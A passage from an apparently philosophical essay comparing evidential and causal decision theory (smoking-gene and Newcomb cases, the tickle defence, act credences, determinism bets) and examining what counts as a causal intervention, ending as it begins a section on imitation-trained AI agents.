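Suppose half of carriers and 5 per cent of others develop cancer, and a woman values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100. The cancer rate is about 36 per cent among smokers and about 6 per cent among non-smokers. If she uses these rates, as EDT seems to require, smoking is worth about 10 − 36 = −26 and not smoking about −6, so she should not smoke. Under CDT, her chance of carrying the gene stays at 20 per cent whatever she chooses, so her risk of cancer is 14 per cent either way. Smoking is then worth 10 − 14 = −4 and not smoking −14, so she should smoke.

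Nearly everyone agrees that avoiding a harmless pleasure would be pointless here. Sjölander proposes comparing decision theories objectively by asking how a whole population would fare if education or policy made everybody follow the same one. If everyone followed EDT and relied on the observed rates, nobody would smoke, a fifth would still carry the gene, and the average utility would be −14. If everyone followed CDT, it would be −4. This test is less helpful in Newcomb's problem. If people learned their decision theory before the examination, the predictor could detect it and fill the boxes accordingly. The test would then measure the value of being a certain kind of person.

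Defenders of EDT have a good reply about the gene. Presumably the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and the woman can tell whether she has one. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a craving like hers carry the gene, and that the gene influences smoking in no other way. Then 60 per cent carry it both among those who give in to the craving and among those who resist. Once she has noticed her craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether she carries the gene. Smoking then has an advantage of 10 under EDT, as it does under CDT. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the noticeable feeling through which the gene is supposed to work.

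Ellery Eells extended the defence to Newcomb's problem in the early 1980s. The woman's beliefs and desires produce her choice, and the predictor based the forecast on them too. If she knows these beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. Menzies and Price's agent probability also removes this evidential link, but it does so by supposing that the choice is free. Eells doesn't need to suppose this, because his agent applies ordinary conditional probability to everything she knows about herself.

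But the defence depends on how much she does know. Suppose the gene has a second influence that she can't feel, perhaps by making arguments for smoking seem slightly more convincing. Among people with her craving, 80 per cent of carriers now smoke and 50 per cent of non-carriers do. The probability of the gene is then

0.48 / 0.68 ≈ 0.71 if she smokes, and 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38 if she doesn't.

With the same utilities as before, the expected utility under EDT is about −27 for smoking and about −22 for not smoking, so according to EDT she should again give up a harmless pleasure.

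The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several agents in this position. Lewis and John Pollock pointed to agents who don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't base their choices on them. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know both and still not know how they lead to her choice. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, models deliberation as a step-by-step process and finds some such processes for which the defence succeeds. He accepts that the theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she decides.

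Neal defines Newcomb's problem in a way that excludes the tickle defence. He requires that nothing the participant knows, including how her deliberation is going, changes her probability that the forecast matches her choice. If he is right that such cases could be built, the defence can show at most that EDT and CDT usually agree. Howard Sobel thought that even when EDT gives the right answer, it does so for the wrong reason. That seems fair in the gene case, since smoking would be just as harmless if the woman had never noticed her craving.

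### Can an agent predict what she is about to choose?

Some philosophers think EDT relies on a probability that no deliberating agent can have. The standard definition of P(O | A) is P(O and A) divided by P(A), where P(A) is an act credence, the agent's degree of belief that she will perform an act she is still deliberating about. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi denied that agents have act credences. Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction," and he held that Newcomb's problem rests on the mistake of assigning act credences. James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz, Alan Hájek and Ahmed disagree.

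EDT might survive even if Levi were right. Ramsey thought that a person can have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p, when she is deciding whether to make p true and not trying to find out whether it is. We could then take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them. But if an agent has no views about how likely she is to act, that might explain why her act is no evidence about its causes, so the dispute also matters for the direction of causation.

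One argument against act credences starts from Ramsey's view that a person's degree of belief in something is what her choices among bets reveal. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that this method fails for an act the person is now considering. Suppose a diner who slightly prefers tea to coffee is offered $10 if she orders coffee. If she orders it, we learn that she prefers coffee and $10 to tea, but not how likely she thought she was to order coffee, because the bet has become a payment for doing so.

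Rabinowicz accepts that bets can't measure act credences but denies that agents therefore lack them. A thermometer that warms the liquid around it gives a misleading reading, but the liquid still has a temperature. The objection is sound unless a degree of belief is just a disposition to bet, as in Ramsey's model.

Hájek argues that if agents had no degrees of belief about their own choices while deliberating, they would have to lack other beliefs too. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a degree of belief about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry either. These beliefs would also vanish when he started deliberating and reappear when he stopped, although he had received no new evidence. And it seems odd that onlookers could predict his choice when he can't,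 since he knows more about himself than they do.

Liu and Price reply in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) that such gaps in a person's probabilities are familiar. Suppose Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent sure, and she will have no new figure until she makes up her mind. Until then, she also has no settled view about whether the butler will strike again. Liu and Price suggest that deliberating about what to do is also a way of making up one's mind, and that it leaves the same kind of gap.

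The comparison makes the gaps look harmless, but it doesn't show that they are unavoidable. Marple's gap would disappear if she could think instantly. Liu and Price therefore look for a deeper reason in what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining, not your state of mind, and your answer also tells them what you believe. You would use evidence about yourself only to say what you believed yesterday or will believe tomorrow.

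Moran also applies this to action. Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast whose landlady asks him whether he will have toast today, and also whether he expects to order it. The first question makes him consider whether to have toast. The second is odd because, while he is still deciding, he can answer it only by answering the first. The landlady could predict his order from what he has eaten all week. He could predict tomorrow's order the same way, but if he predicted today's that way, he would have stopped deciding.

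They defend this as the valid core of Levi's slogan. While an agent is deliberating, she can't settle what she will do by weighing evidence about herself, because she is responsible for settling it by weighing reasons. She can still have an opinion about what she will do. For example, she may be leaning towards toast, and know that she is, because she has provisionally decided on it. Her phone might also store a prediction of her order, but the phone isn't responsible for the decision.

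On this reading, much of the disagreement with Joyce is about words. Joyce treats intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs, so an agent who partly intends to order toast believes to some degree that she will. But he also holds that she may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, and that it is always a fallacy to argue "I will probably do this, so I should". Levi could accept both points and still decline to call the intention a belief. Liu and Price seem right about this, though their conclusion depends on a demanding idea of an agent as whatever takes responsibility for a choice. A simpler system that used one part to select actions and another to forecast them need not fit that idea.

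### Does this cut the act off from the past?

Transparency concerns how an agent knows what she will do. It doesn't directly imply that her act is no evidence about the past. The woman facing the gene problem could refuse to predict whether she will smoke, and still believe that her chance of carrying the gene is 69 per cent if she smokes and 3 per cent if she doesn't.

To break this link, we have to apply transparency under the supposition that she carries the gene. A statistician would then give her a 90 per cent chance of smoking. But if she asks herself what she would do in that case, she will consider the reasons for and against smoking, which are the same with or without the gene. So while deliberating, she has no reason to think she is more likely to smoke if she has the gene. If the act is equally likely either way, then by Bayes' theorem her probability of having the gene stays at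 20 per cent whatever she chooses. Joyce similarly claims that a deliberating agent can adjust the probabilities of her acts at will, including their probabilities given various states of the world.

Ismael and Price reply that Joyce's claim goes too far. Suppose someone on a river bank is deciding whether to jump in. She will be wet a moment later if she jumps and dry if she doesn't. If Joyce is right, she could decide that she is no more likely to have jumped if she ends up wet than if she ends up dry. But then jumping would no longer be evidence that she will get wet, and she would have no idea what her choice would lead to. Ismael and Price would let her adjust the probability of her act given some state only if that state is not an effect of the act.

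This restriction is sensible, but it relies on knowing which states are effects, and that is what causal perspectivalists are trying to explain. Transparency has no direction in time. It applies equally to suppositions about the next minute and about a gene inherited at conception. So it can't explain why deliberation stops an act from being evidence about its past but not about its future. Perspectivalists need something else, such as Price's observation that people deliberate just before they act.

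Pearl wrote a short verse advising people to ignore the evidence that an act provides about earlier facts when deciding whether to perform it. Ismael and Price point out that Ramsey made the stronger claim that an agent has no such evidence while she is deciding. They prefer Ramsey's version because a rational person shouldn't ignore evidence she has.

Newcomb's problem makes Ramsey's version hard to accept. Suppose that the predictor's record comes entirely from people who deliberated carefully. Once the woman has picked up both boxes, but before she opens them, she should be 90 per cent confident that the opaque one is empty. She knew in advance that she would be this confident if she took both. It would be strange if this connection did not exist a second earlier just because she was still deciding. A causal decision theorist can accept this evidence and say, with Pearl, that it should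 not guide the choice. That position is consistent, but transparency does not support it.

### Betting on the distant past

If acts and earlier events are connected strongly enough, ignoring the connection begins to look irrational even to people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed devised several cases to show this. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes that the laws of nature are deterministic but that she is still free to choose, a combination philosophers call soft determinism. Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket bearing the proposition P, which says that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the laws, determines that Suzie will now lower her hand. She must raise or lower her hand, and each movement places a bet.

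| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lowers her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie can't influence the state of the world millions of years ago. Whether P is true or false, raising her hand pays $9 more than lowering it, so CDT recommends raising it. But if she raises it, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out beforehand. CDT therefore recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

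The recommendation comes from Lewis's small miracles, which let us imagine a different act while keeping the past as it was. Suzie can win the $10 only in a world containing such a miracle, so raising her hand is in effect a bet at ten to one that the laws of nature are about to be broken, even though she is certain they are not.

Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the case on, in seminars and pubs, preferred to lower the hand, including the causal decision theorists. This evidence is informal, but it shows that people respond differently to this case than to Newcomb's problem, where many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the predictor never erred.

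Ahmed offers a version with probabilistic laws to answer the objection that the case may only show that nobody can choose freely in a deterministic world. Suppose the laws make it 80 per cent likely that an earlier state Q obtained if Suzie lowers her hand, and 20 per cent likely if she raises it. Raising now wins $3 if Q obtained and loses $1 if it didn't, while lowering wins $1 if Q obtained and loses $3 if it didn't. Raising still pays $2 more in either case, yet it has an expected loss of 20 cents, while lowering has an expected gain of 20 cents. But this version is Newcomb's problem, with the early universe as an 80 per cent accurate predictor, so anyone who would take both boxes can consistently raise her hand here. The objection to CDT is strongest when some combinations of act and past are impossible, not just unlikely.

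Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a family of theories, including EDT and all the usual versions of CDT, has trouble with such cases. In these theories, an act's value is the expected result on the supposition that the agent performs it, where each theory prescribes how to make that supposition. Elga compares two choices with the same acts and the same beliefs. Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that the agent thinks is probably true, and let H be the proposition that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, implies that she will raise her hand.

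In one choice, she raises her hand to say that D is true and keeps it down to say that D is false, and she wants only to speak the truth. It seems obvious that she should raise it. In the other, she gets a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. She has no influence over H, so by the reasoning that recommends two boxes she should keep it down. Elga shows that no theory in the family can give both answers:

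1. Suppose that she raises her hand. If D is true, H must be true as well, so H is at least as probable as D.
2. Suppose that she keeps it down. H and D can't both be true, so H is at most as probable as the falsity of D.
3. She should raise her hand to affirm D only if D is more probable, supposing that she raises it, than the falsity of D is, supposing that she doesn't.
4. So H is more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she doesn't. If the prize for H is large enough, the theory will tell her to raise her hand in the second choice too.

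In *Decision-making under determinism*, Wolfgang Schwarz traces the difficulty to the requirement in causal decision theory that agents hold fixed whatever they can't influence. They can't influence the distant past or the laws of nature, but under determinism these together settle what they will do. An agent who holds both fixed therefore can't consider more than one act.

Causal decision theorists have responded by giving up different parts of this picture. Cian Dorr argues that if someone had acted differently in a deterministic world, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. On a version of CDT based on this view, Suzie should lower her hand, because P would have been true if she had lowered it and false if she had raised it. Albert and Loewer already accept tiny differences in the past, so their accounts fit well with Dorr's proposal. The drawback is that something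 outside the agent's causal influence may depend on her choice, and Schwarz notes that Ahmed objects to relying on such a connection.

In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren also blame the theory of counterfactuals rather than CDT itself. They suggest adding impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals, so that we can suppose an agent acts differently without supposing that the laws would have been different. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024), Melissa Fusco questions an assumption of Elga's proof. Fusco treats the laws as predictors and denies that a causal decision theorist must evaluate both choices by supposing acts in the same way from the same starting probabilities.

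In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Boris Kment proposes changing the rule for evaluating acts so that an agent judges each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect. Suzie's lowering her hand is compatible with the distant past and the laws only if P is true, so it wins $1. Raising it is compatible with them only if P is false, so it loses $1. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, both acts are compatible with a full box and with an empty one, so the assumption changes nothing and the agent should take both boxes. These verdicts match most causal decision theorists' intuitions about the two cases. If they accept the rule, however, they can no longer say that an act is right whenever it has a better result in every state of the world.

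Ahmed considers another way out, the agency theory of causation. On that theory, lowering her hand is an effective means for Suzie to make P true, since the connection holds even if she chooses freely. Lowering her hand therefore counts as a cause of P, so CDT tells her to do it. Ahmed objects that, if determinism is true, the theory implies that every act causes all the past events that determined it. He thinks a theory with this consequence is not about causation at all.

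The consequence may be narrower than he supposes. Dummett's ticket holder had to give up her belief about the red hat because she could check the result before deciding whether to wear it. Suzie can't check P before deciding, because anyone who told her that P was true would also be telling her that she was going to lower her hand, and she would have nothing left to decide. Although P describes a remote date, it fails Ramsey's test for belonging to the past, which is that we can know about it without knowing our present intentions. The position of a single molecule on that Christmas Day passes, because she could learn it and still not know what she will do. So an agency theorist can say that Suzie has some control over whether P is true without saying that she has any over where that molecule was.

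## What makes an action an intervention on one variable and not another?

When Suzie bets by raising or lowering her hand, everyone agrees that she acts on her hand. The only dispute is about what else this determines. In many other cases, it is unclear which variable an agent has acted on. A government that wants to know how national income affects employment could cut taxes, build roads or lower interest rates, and each of these might raise national income. In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) ask which such measures would count as interventions on national income. Some may also create jobs directly, in which case we would learn little about the effect of income from a rise in employment.

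The usual answer is that an intervention on X affects other variables only through X. To decide whether a road-building programme is an intervention on national income, we have to know whether it creates jobs by any route that bypasses national income. That depends on the causal graph, which the intervention was supposed to help us discover. Woodward accepts this circularity, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks causal direction comes from what agents can do, since they can't use causal direction to decide what an agent has done.

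The same circle appears in the mathematics. A causal graph splits the joint probability of the variables into factors, one for each variable given its direct causes. An intervention replaces one factor and leaves the others alone. With two variables, the joint probability splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

The joint distribution P(x, y) equals both P(x)P(y | x) and P(y)P(x | y), whichever variable is the cause. If X causes Y, an intervention on Y replaces P(y | x) and leaves P(x) unchanged. If Y causes X, it replaces P(y) and leaves P(x | y) unchanged. We therefore need to know the causal direction before we can say which factor an action should leave unchanged.

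### Knobs, hinges and hours

Janzing and Garrido Mejia illustrate the problem with a box that has a row of knobs and a row of displays, each showing a voltage inside the box. If turning the third knob changes the third and fifth displays, the knob may act on the third voltage, which then influences the fifth, or it may act on both directly.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia doubt that opening the box and following the wires solves the general problem. Following a wire from a knob to a voltage is the same kind of inquiry as following a wire from one voltage to another, so there is no reason to expect it to be easier. Variables such as national income also have no wires to follow. In another version of the box, a window shows metal arms joined by hinges. Four numbers are enough to describe the arms' position, but they could be hinge heights, angles, or a mixture. Whether a knob changes only one of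 the four depends on which numbers we choose, and even a perfect view of the machinery doesn't determine that choice.

Their example of a 24-hour day shows how a definition can make separate interventions impossible. Let W, E, S and O be the hours a man spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. Then

W + E + S + O = 24,

so nobody could set all four to 7. Suppose he normally works for nine hours and exercises for one, and today he works for eight and exercises for two. If he feels better, is that because he exercised more or because he worked less? We might say that he intervened on exercise if exercise was what he had in mind. But people don't always understand their own motives, as Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out, and it would be odd if the effect of exercise on health depended on them.

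Janzing and Garrido Mejia reject the option of treating the knobs as the only things anyone ever sets and studying only their effects. This would avoid these puzzles, but they object that it means giving up on understanding what happens inside the box.

### One urn, two arrows

One proposal is to start with the actions and derive the causal graph from them. We first specify a set of elementary actions and stipulate that each changes the mechanism of exactly one variable. X then causes Y if the set consists of actions that change P(x) but not P(y | x) and actions that change P(y | x) but not P(x).

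A variation on one of their examples shows how much depends on the choice of actions. Every morning someone fills an urn with 20 balls, 5 to 15 of them blue and the rest red. Anna and Ben can each swap a red ball for a blue one, or the reverse. Anna can also add or remove red balls, and Ben can add or remove blue ones. We can check what each action does to the two possible pairs of factors.

| Action | How many are blue | Red, given blue | How many are red | Blue, given red |
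|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange a red ball for a blue one | changes | still 20 − blue | changes | still 20 − red |
| Add a red ball | same | now 21 − blue | changes | now 21 − red |
| Add a blue ball | changes | now 21 − blue | same | now 21 − red |

For Anna, the arrow runs from blue to red, because exchanging balls changes only the distribution of blue, and adding a red ball changes only the rule that gives red from blue. The opposite arrow fails for her because adding a red ball changes both the distribution of red and the rule that gives blue from red. For Ben, the arrow runs from red to blue, because exchanging balls changes only the distribution of red, and adding a blue ball changes only the rule that gives blue from red. Someone who could add and remove balls of either colour, but never exchange them, would find no arrow between the two and would attribute the correlation to a common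 cause, the person who fills the urn.

Anna and Ben start with the same urn and the same statistics. They can also produce the same results, because Anna can add a blue ball in two moves, by adding a red one and exchanging it for a blue one. Their arrows differ only because they disagree about what counts as a single move. Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept that causal direction depends on this. In a longer version of their urn, with many kinds of ball, players can exchange each kind only for its neighbours in a series and can add or remove only the kind at one end. If players can instead add or remove only the kind at the other end, every arrow reverses. *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2024), the published version of the paper, concludes that the interface between a system and an outside agent defines the causal relations,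 which are not an internal property of the links between variables.

The arrows still have consequences that anyone can check. If independent coin tosses determine which of Anna's actions take place, LiNGAM, a standard algorithm for inferring causes from data, will also output an arrow from blue to red.

Causal direction also depends on the circumstances, not only on which actions someone chooses to list. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a hutch of rabbits whose keeper can change the number of rabbits, put out more food or give them an appetiser. Suppose there is plenty of food and ten rabbits eat 100 grams each. An eleventh rabbit raises total consumption from 1,000 to 1,100 grams but leaves consumption per rabbit at 100. An appetiser that makes each of the ten eat 120 grams raises the total to 1,200. Consumption per rabbit is therefore the cause and total consumption the effect. Now suppose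 there are only 600 grams of food. An eleventh rabbit leaves the total at 600 grams but reduces consumption per rabbit from 60 grams to about 55, while another 100 grams of food raises both, so total consumption is now the cause. The keeper has the same options in both cases, so the change in food supply reverses the causal direction.

### Is this the same as depending on a direction in time?

Anna and Ben's case does not support Price's claim that agents in different situations can disagree about which event is the cause. Both deliberate before they act, and entropy increases in the same direction for both. They also agree about the result of every action in the table, including those that only one of them can perform. Once each says which actions count as single moves, they have no remaining disagreement.

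Price's reversed creatures would still disagree with us after we had exchanged lists of actions, because they would look for an action's results in what we call its past. Janzing and Garrido Mejia don't address this disagreement. To say that adding a ball changes a distribution, we have to compare the urn before and after the action. So their theory assumes that actions affect what comes later, and covers only how to draw arrows among the variables they affect.

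Their example of a cigarette machine is a useful test because the causal direction seems to run against time. In each purchase, the customer puts in money before a packet drops out. Yet over a day, the number of packets sold causes the total takings. Persuading some smokers to stay away reduces both, while a very small change in price alters the takings but not the number of packets. This is not backward causation, because both interventions happen before the sales they affect. The two daily totals have no order in time, so the order of events within each purchase can't determine which total is the cause.

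### An experiment that cannot fail

One way to avoid the circularity is to stipulate the elementary actions. Jørgensen and colleagues show what happens if the circularity remains, using an imaginary conversation between Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured A and B from the normal-distribution example and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1.

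Omar's first attempt gives B a variance of 7, which is clearly not what Sofia asked for, so he tries again. This time B is always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia tells him that he has set A as well, and that he must change only B and leave A's distribution alone. On his third attempt, B is always 5 and A has mean 0 and variance 1, and Sofia says she was right.

Her prediction couldn't have failed, because she told Omar to keep A's distribution the same and then treated the unchanged distribution as evidence for her model. A rival who believed that B causes A could have done the same. He would have predicted a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5 for A, dismissed Omar's third attempt for disturbing A, and sent him back until the results matched his prediction.

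Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish an action, which someone performs in the world, from an intervention, which is an operation on a model. An interpretation is a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions. A model is valid under an interpretation if it correctly predicts the result of every action that counts as one of its interventions. Sofia's rule counts an action as an intervention only if the action produces the distribution her model predicts for that intervention. Under this rule, any model that fits the observations is valid, whichever way its arrows point, and no experiment can refute such a model.

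It would be natural to look for a better rule, and Jørgensen and colleagues suggest four requirements that a reasonable one might meet:

- D1: If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- D2: An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- D3: Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
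- D4: An action that creates a dependence between variables that the graph rules out does not count as an intervention at all.

They prove that Sofia's rule is the only one that meets all four requirements, at least for actions that change the distribution. Suppose a rule meets them and counts some action as the intervention d.

1. By D4, the action has not created any dependence that the graph rules out. There must then be some intervention b, perhaps one that changes the mechanism of every variable, for which the model predicts exactly the distribution that the action produced.
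2. Add b to the list of interventions. By D1, the action counts as b. By D3, it still counts as d.
3. By D2, the model must predict the same result for b and d. The prediction for b matches what happened, so the prediction for d does too.

An action can therefore count as d only if the prediction for d comes true. For example, if Omar's second attempt counted as setting B to 5, it would also have to count as setting A to 1 and B to 5, for which Sofia's model predicts a different distribution of A. So it can't count as setting B to 5, as Sofia told him.

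The theorem shows that we can't use the model we are testing to determine what counts as an intervention, though experiments are still worthwhile. Jørgensen and colleagues think that working scientists decide this by protocol, background knowledge and convention, usually without saying so. They worry that this may fail when a language model proposes an experiment, a human carries it out, and the language model then judges whether the result refutes a causal model. The human and the language model may have different unspoken ideas of what it means to change only B.

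### What each way out costs

A rule that lets experiments refute models has to violate at least one of the four requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues work through the options.

| What counts as an intervention on a variable | Requirement given up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only an action that makes the variable independent of its direct causes | D1 | Milder influences don't count, even when the model predicts their results correctly |
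| Any action that gives the variable the required distribution, whatever else it does | D2 | An action that changes two variables at once can refute a sensible model |
| Only the simplest action that does so | D1 and D2 | We need a measure of simplicity from outside the model |
| Whichever action fits, with a fixed ranking to settle doubtful cases | D3 | The rule is artificial, and serves only to show that such a rule is possible |
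| Sofia's rule, but allowing new dependences | D4 | A model with an arrow between every pair of variables remains irrefutable |

Giving up D4 would be no help to Omar, since both of the models he is comparing have an arrow between A and B.

The rules that give up D1 or D2 do better, as a simplified example about cholesterol shows. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. Suppose they vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and a score for heart disease is 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. Among untreated people, each extra unit of total cholesterol goes with an extra 0.5 on the score. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease fits these observations and predicts that raising total cholesterol by one unit will raise the score by 0.5. But a diet that raises LDL by one unit raises the score by 2, and a drug that raises HDL by one unit lowers it by 1.

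Under Sofia's rule, neither result refutes the model. An action counts as raising total cholesterol by one unit only if it raises LDL and HDL by half a unit each, because 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Under either of the first two rules in the table, the diet refutes the model. That seems right, since a doctor who relied on the model would mislead her patients. Under the rule that accepts any action with the required result, the opposite arrow fails too, so total cholesterol and heart disease have no valid causal model.

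That rule can also be too harsh. Omar's second attempt would refute Sofia's model even if he had moved two dials at once. The rule can even favour an arrow that seems to point the wrong way. Suppose that Z₁ influences Z₂, that each is 0 or 1 equally often, and that they match 60 per cent of the time. The only actions available are four buttons, each of which fixes one variable and adjusts the other. For example, one button sets Z₂ to 1 and makes Z₁ equal 1 with probability 0.6. If Z₁ causes Z₂, setting Z₂ should leave the probability that Z₁ equals 1 at 50 per cent, so the button refutes the model that describes how the process runs. The reversed model predicts 60 per cent, and it also passes the tests with the other three buttons. Jørgensen and colleagues tuned the buttons to get this result, but an agent who had no other way to act would be better off with the reversed model.

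Choosing the simplest action avoids much of this, and it matches how people normally think. If a volunteer in a study of smoking also takes up running to protect his heart, we don't treat the result as the effect of smoking. But "simplest" has several meanings. In a row of six positions, there are prizes at 1, 3 and 5 and penalties at 2, 4 and 6, and going left means moving to 1, 2 or 3. If the simplest way of going left is the least specific one, picking among the three with equal probability, then a model that predicts a prize two times in three is valid. If the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, and position 2 is the closest, then going left always brings a penalty and the model is false.

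Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition resembles the rule that gives up D2, but it allows only elementary actions and requires at least one for every variable. Jørgensen and colleagues object to this last requirement. Suppose a doctor can change who receives a treatment, but nobody can change the confounder that influences both treatment and recovery, or the way the treatment works. A graph of the three variables would predict the results of everything the doctor can do, yet it would not be valid under the definition. The objection seems right, since a graph is often useful precisely because no available action disturbs most of it.

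### Does the world settle which variable was acted on?

A philosopher who thinks causal direction is objective can reply that urns and averages are special cases, and that in many systems nobody has to stipulate which actions are elementary. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a real experiment in which a child places a ball on a sloping track and sensors further along measure its speed. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, which changes the distribution of starting positions but not the speed that results from each position. Moving the sensors changes the speeds but not the positions. To change the distribution of speeds while keeping the distribution of positions for each speed, we would have to change both the child's behaviour and the sensors, and adjust one to match the other. So we learn that position is the cause from what can change separately in the apparatus.

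Location can help in a similar way. A voltage belongs to a particular component, and no signal travels faster than light, so we can ask whether a signal from the person turning the knob reaches that component directly or only through another. In artificial neural networks, which engineers build as causal models, Jørgensen and colleagues see no ambiguity about what it means to intervene on the activation of a single neuron. The graph is the wiring of the network, so even Sofia's rule causes no problem there. They regard these networks as an exception.

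The reply works for quantities that have their own place or their own mechanism. It doesn't work for totals, averages and shares, which include most of the variables in economics. In an invented market, northern shops copy their wholesalers' prices, while southern wholesalers copy their shops' prices, so average wholesale and retail prices are always equal. A regulator who can act only in the north finds that changing wholesale prices moves both averages, while changing shop prices moves only the retail average. She concludes that the wholesale average is the cause. A regulator who can act only in the south concludes that the retail average is. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give an abstract version of this case. How each firm sets its prices is an objective fact, and each regulator is right about the effects of her own actions, but there is no further fact about which average is the cause.

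Even when facts about the world fix the causal graph, an agent still has to work out how her own options correspond to interventions on it. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, describe a novelist deciding whether to write science fiction or romance. Data from a bookseller who classifies each book by genre suggest that romance sells better. But deciding to write a romance is not the same as setting the variable "genre" to romance. She may have no talent for it. She could also write pure science fiction designed to make the bookseller's algorithm classify it as romance, and the data would be little help in predicting how that book would sell.

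Johnston and colleagues prove that a decision maker may treat her actions as interventions on an observed variable if three conditions hold. The first is precedent, which means that people have already done everything she might do, in every circumstance she might face, and that her data include the consequences, though she need not know which records go with which action. Second, she must observe a particular conditional independence in the data. Third, she must assume that the conditional probabilities don't match exactly by coincidence, which is one way to state that causal mechanisms are independent. This is progress because the conditions concern her options and her data, not an ideal experiment. However, they justify the third condition by assuming the direction of certain causal relations. Their result therefore lets someone with some causal knowledge extend it to her own choices, but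 it doesn't produce causal knowledge from correlations alone.

### Can beliefs replace interventions?

We might avoid the problem by dropping interventions and using only ordinary probabilities. Pearl holds that claims about interventions can't be reduced to claims about probability. Mohseni (2025) disputed a claimed proof of this in a talk at the University of Pittsburgh, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, and announced a general reduction within the same kind of causal model.

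*Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019) explains how such a reduction can work. The trick is to use a single probabilistic model for both the world before an intervention and the world after it. Consider A and B again, and suppose a researcher thinks that A → B and B → A are equally likely. Her model includes measurements that nobody has interfered with and measurements taken after someone has set B to 5. She sets B to 5 and finds that A is 2.5. The probability density of this result is about 0.018 if A causes B and 0.564 if B causes A, so her probability for B → A becomes

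0.564 / (0.564 + 0.018) ≈ 0.97.

She has used only Bayes' theorem, but she had to decide beforehand how A would behave under each hypothesis once someone had set B, and assume that she set only B. Omar's problem therefore remains, now as a question about which probabilities to start with. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) makes the related point that, on Pearl's definition, a network is causal only with respect to a collection of interventional distributions, so we have to specify those distributions to establish that the network is causal.

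Mohseni also proposes a theorem for causal reasoning in the style of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti considered someone who thinks that the order of a series of coin tosses makes no difference to its probability, however long the series. He proved that her beliefs must match those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. The coin's apparent bias thus comes from a symmetry in her beliefs, which de Finetti called exchangeability. If a causal version succeeded, causal structure might come from an agent's beliefs about her actions in the same way, which would fit Ramsey's view of causation well. *The role of exchangeability in causal inference* (2020) had already argued that exchangeability is enough for causal inference, without Pearl's do-operator.

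How much this achieves depends on whether the symmetry is reasonable. Johnston and colleagues prove a theorem of this type but find that the symmetry it needs is usually unreasonable. An agent would have to treat a large enough body of past observations as interchangeable with the results of her own experiments. Coco, for example, would have to treat the migraine rate on evenings when he ordinarily eats chocolate as a substitute for the much lower rate he would find if he tossed a coin to decide whether to eat it. More generally, Ibeling and Icard prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that causal inference without substantial assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of causal models, meaning one that is negligibly small in a technical sense. A Bayesian still needs these assumptions, though she can put them into her prior beliefs.

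In *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, Ortega (2014) concluded, contrary to Mohseni, that Bayesian probability has to include causal interventions before it can describe an agent. The two positions may be closer than they sound. A Bayesian can treat "I set B to 5" and "B is 5" as different propositions, each with its own consequences for A. She then needs no special operation, as long as she never conditions on the second when she should condition on the first.

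## What goes wrong when a model treats its own actions as evidence?

A Bayesian who distinguishes "I set B to 5" from "B is 5" can safely update on either. Many AI systems learn from records that don't make this distinction. Engineers record the actions and observations of an expert, such as a driver or someone guiding a robot arm, and train a model to predict each item from those before it. They can then run the model as an agent. It samples an action from its prediction of what the expert would do next, carries it out, adds the action and the result to the history, and predicts again. Language models write text in much the same way. They learn from human writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and when they generate text, they add each token to the history before predicting the next.

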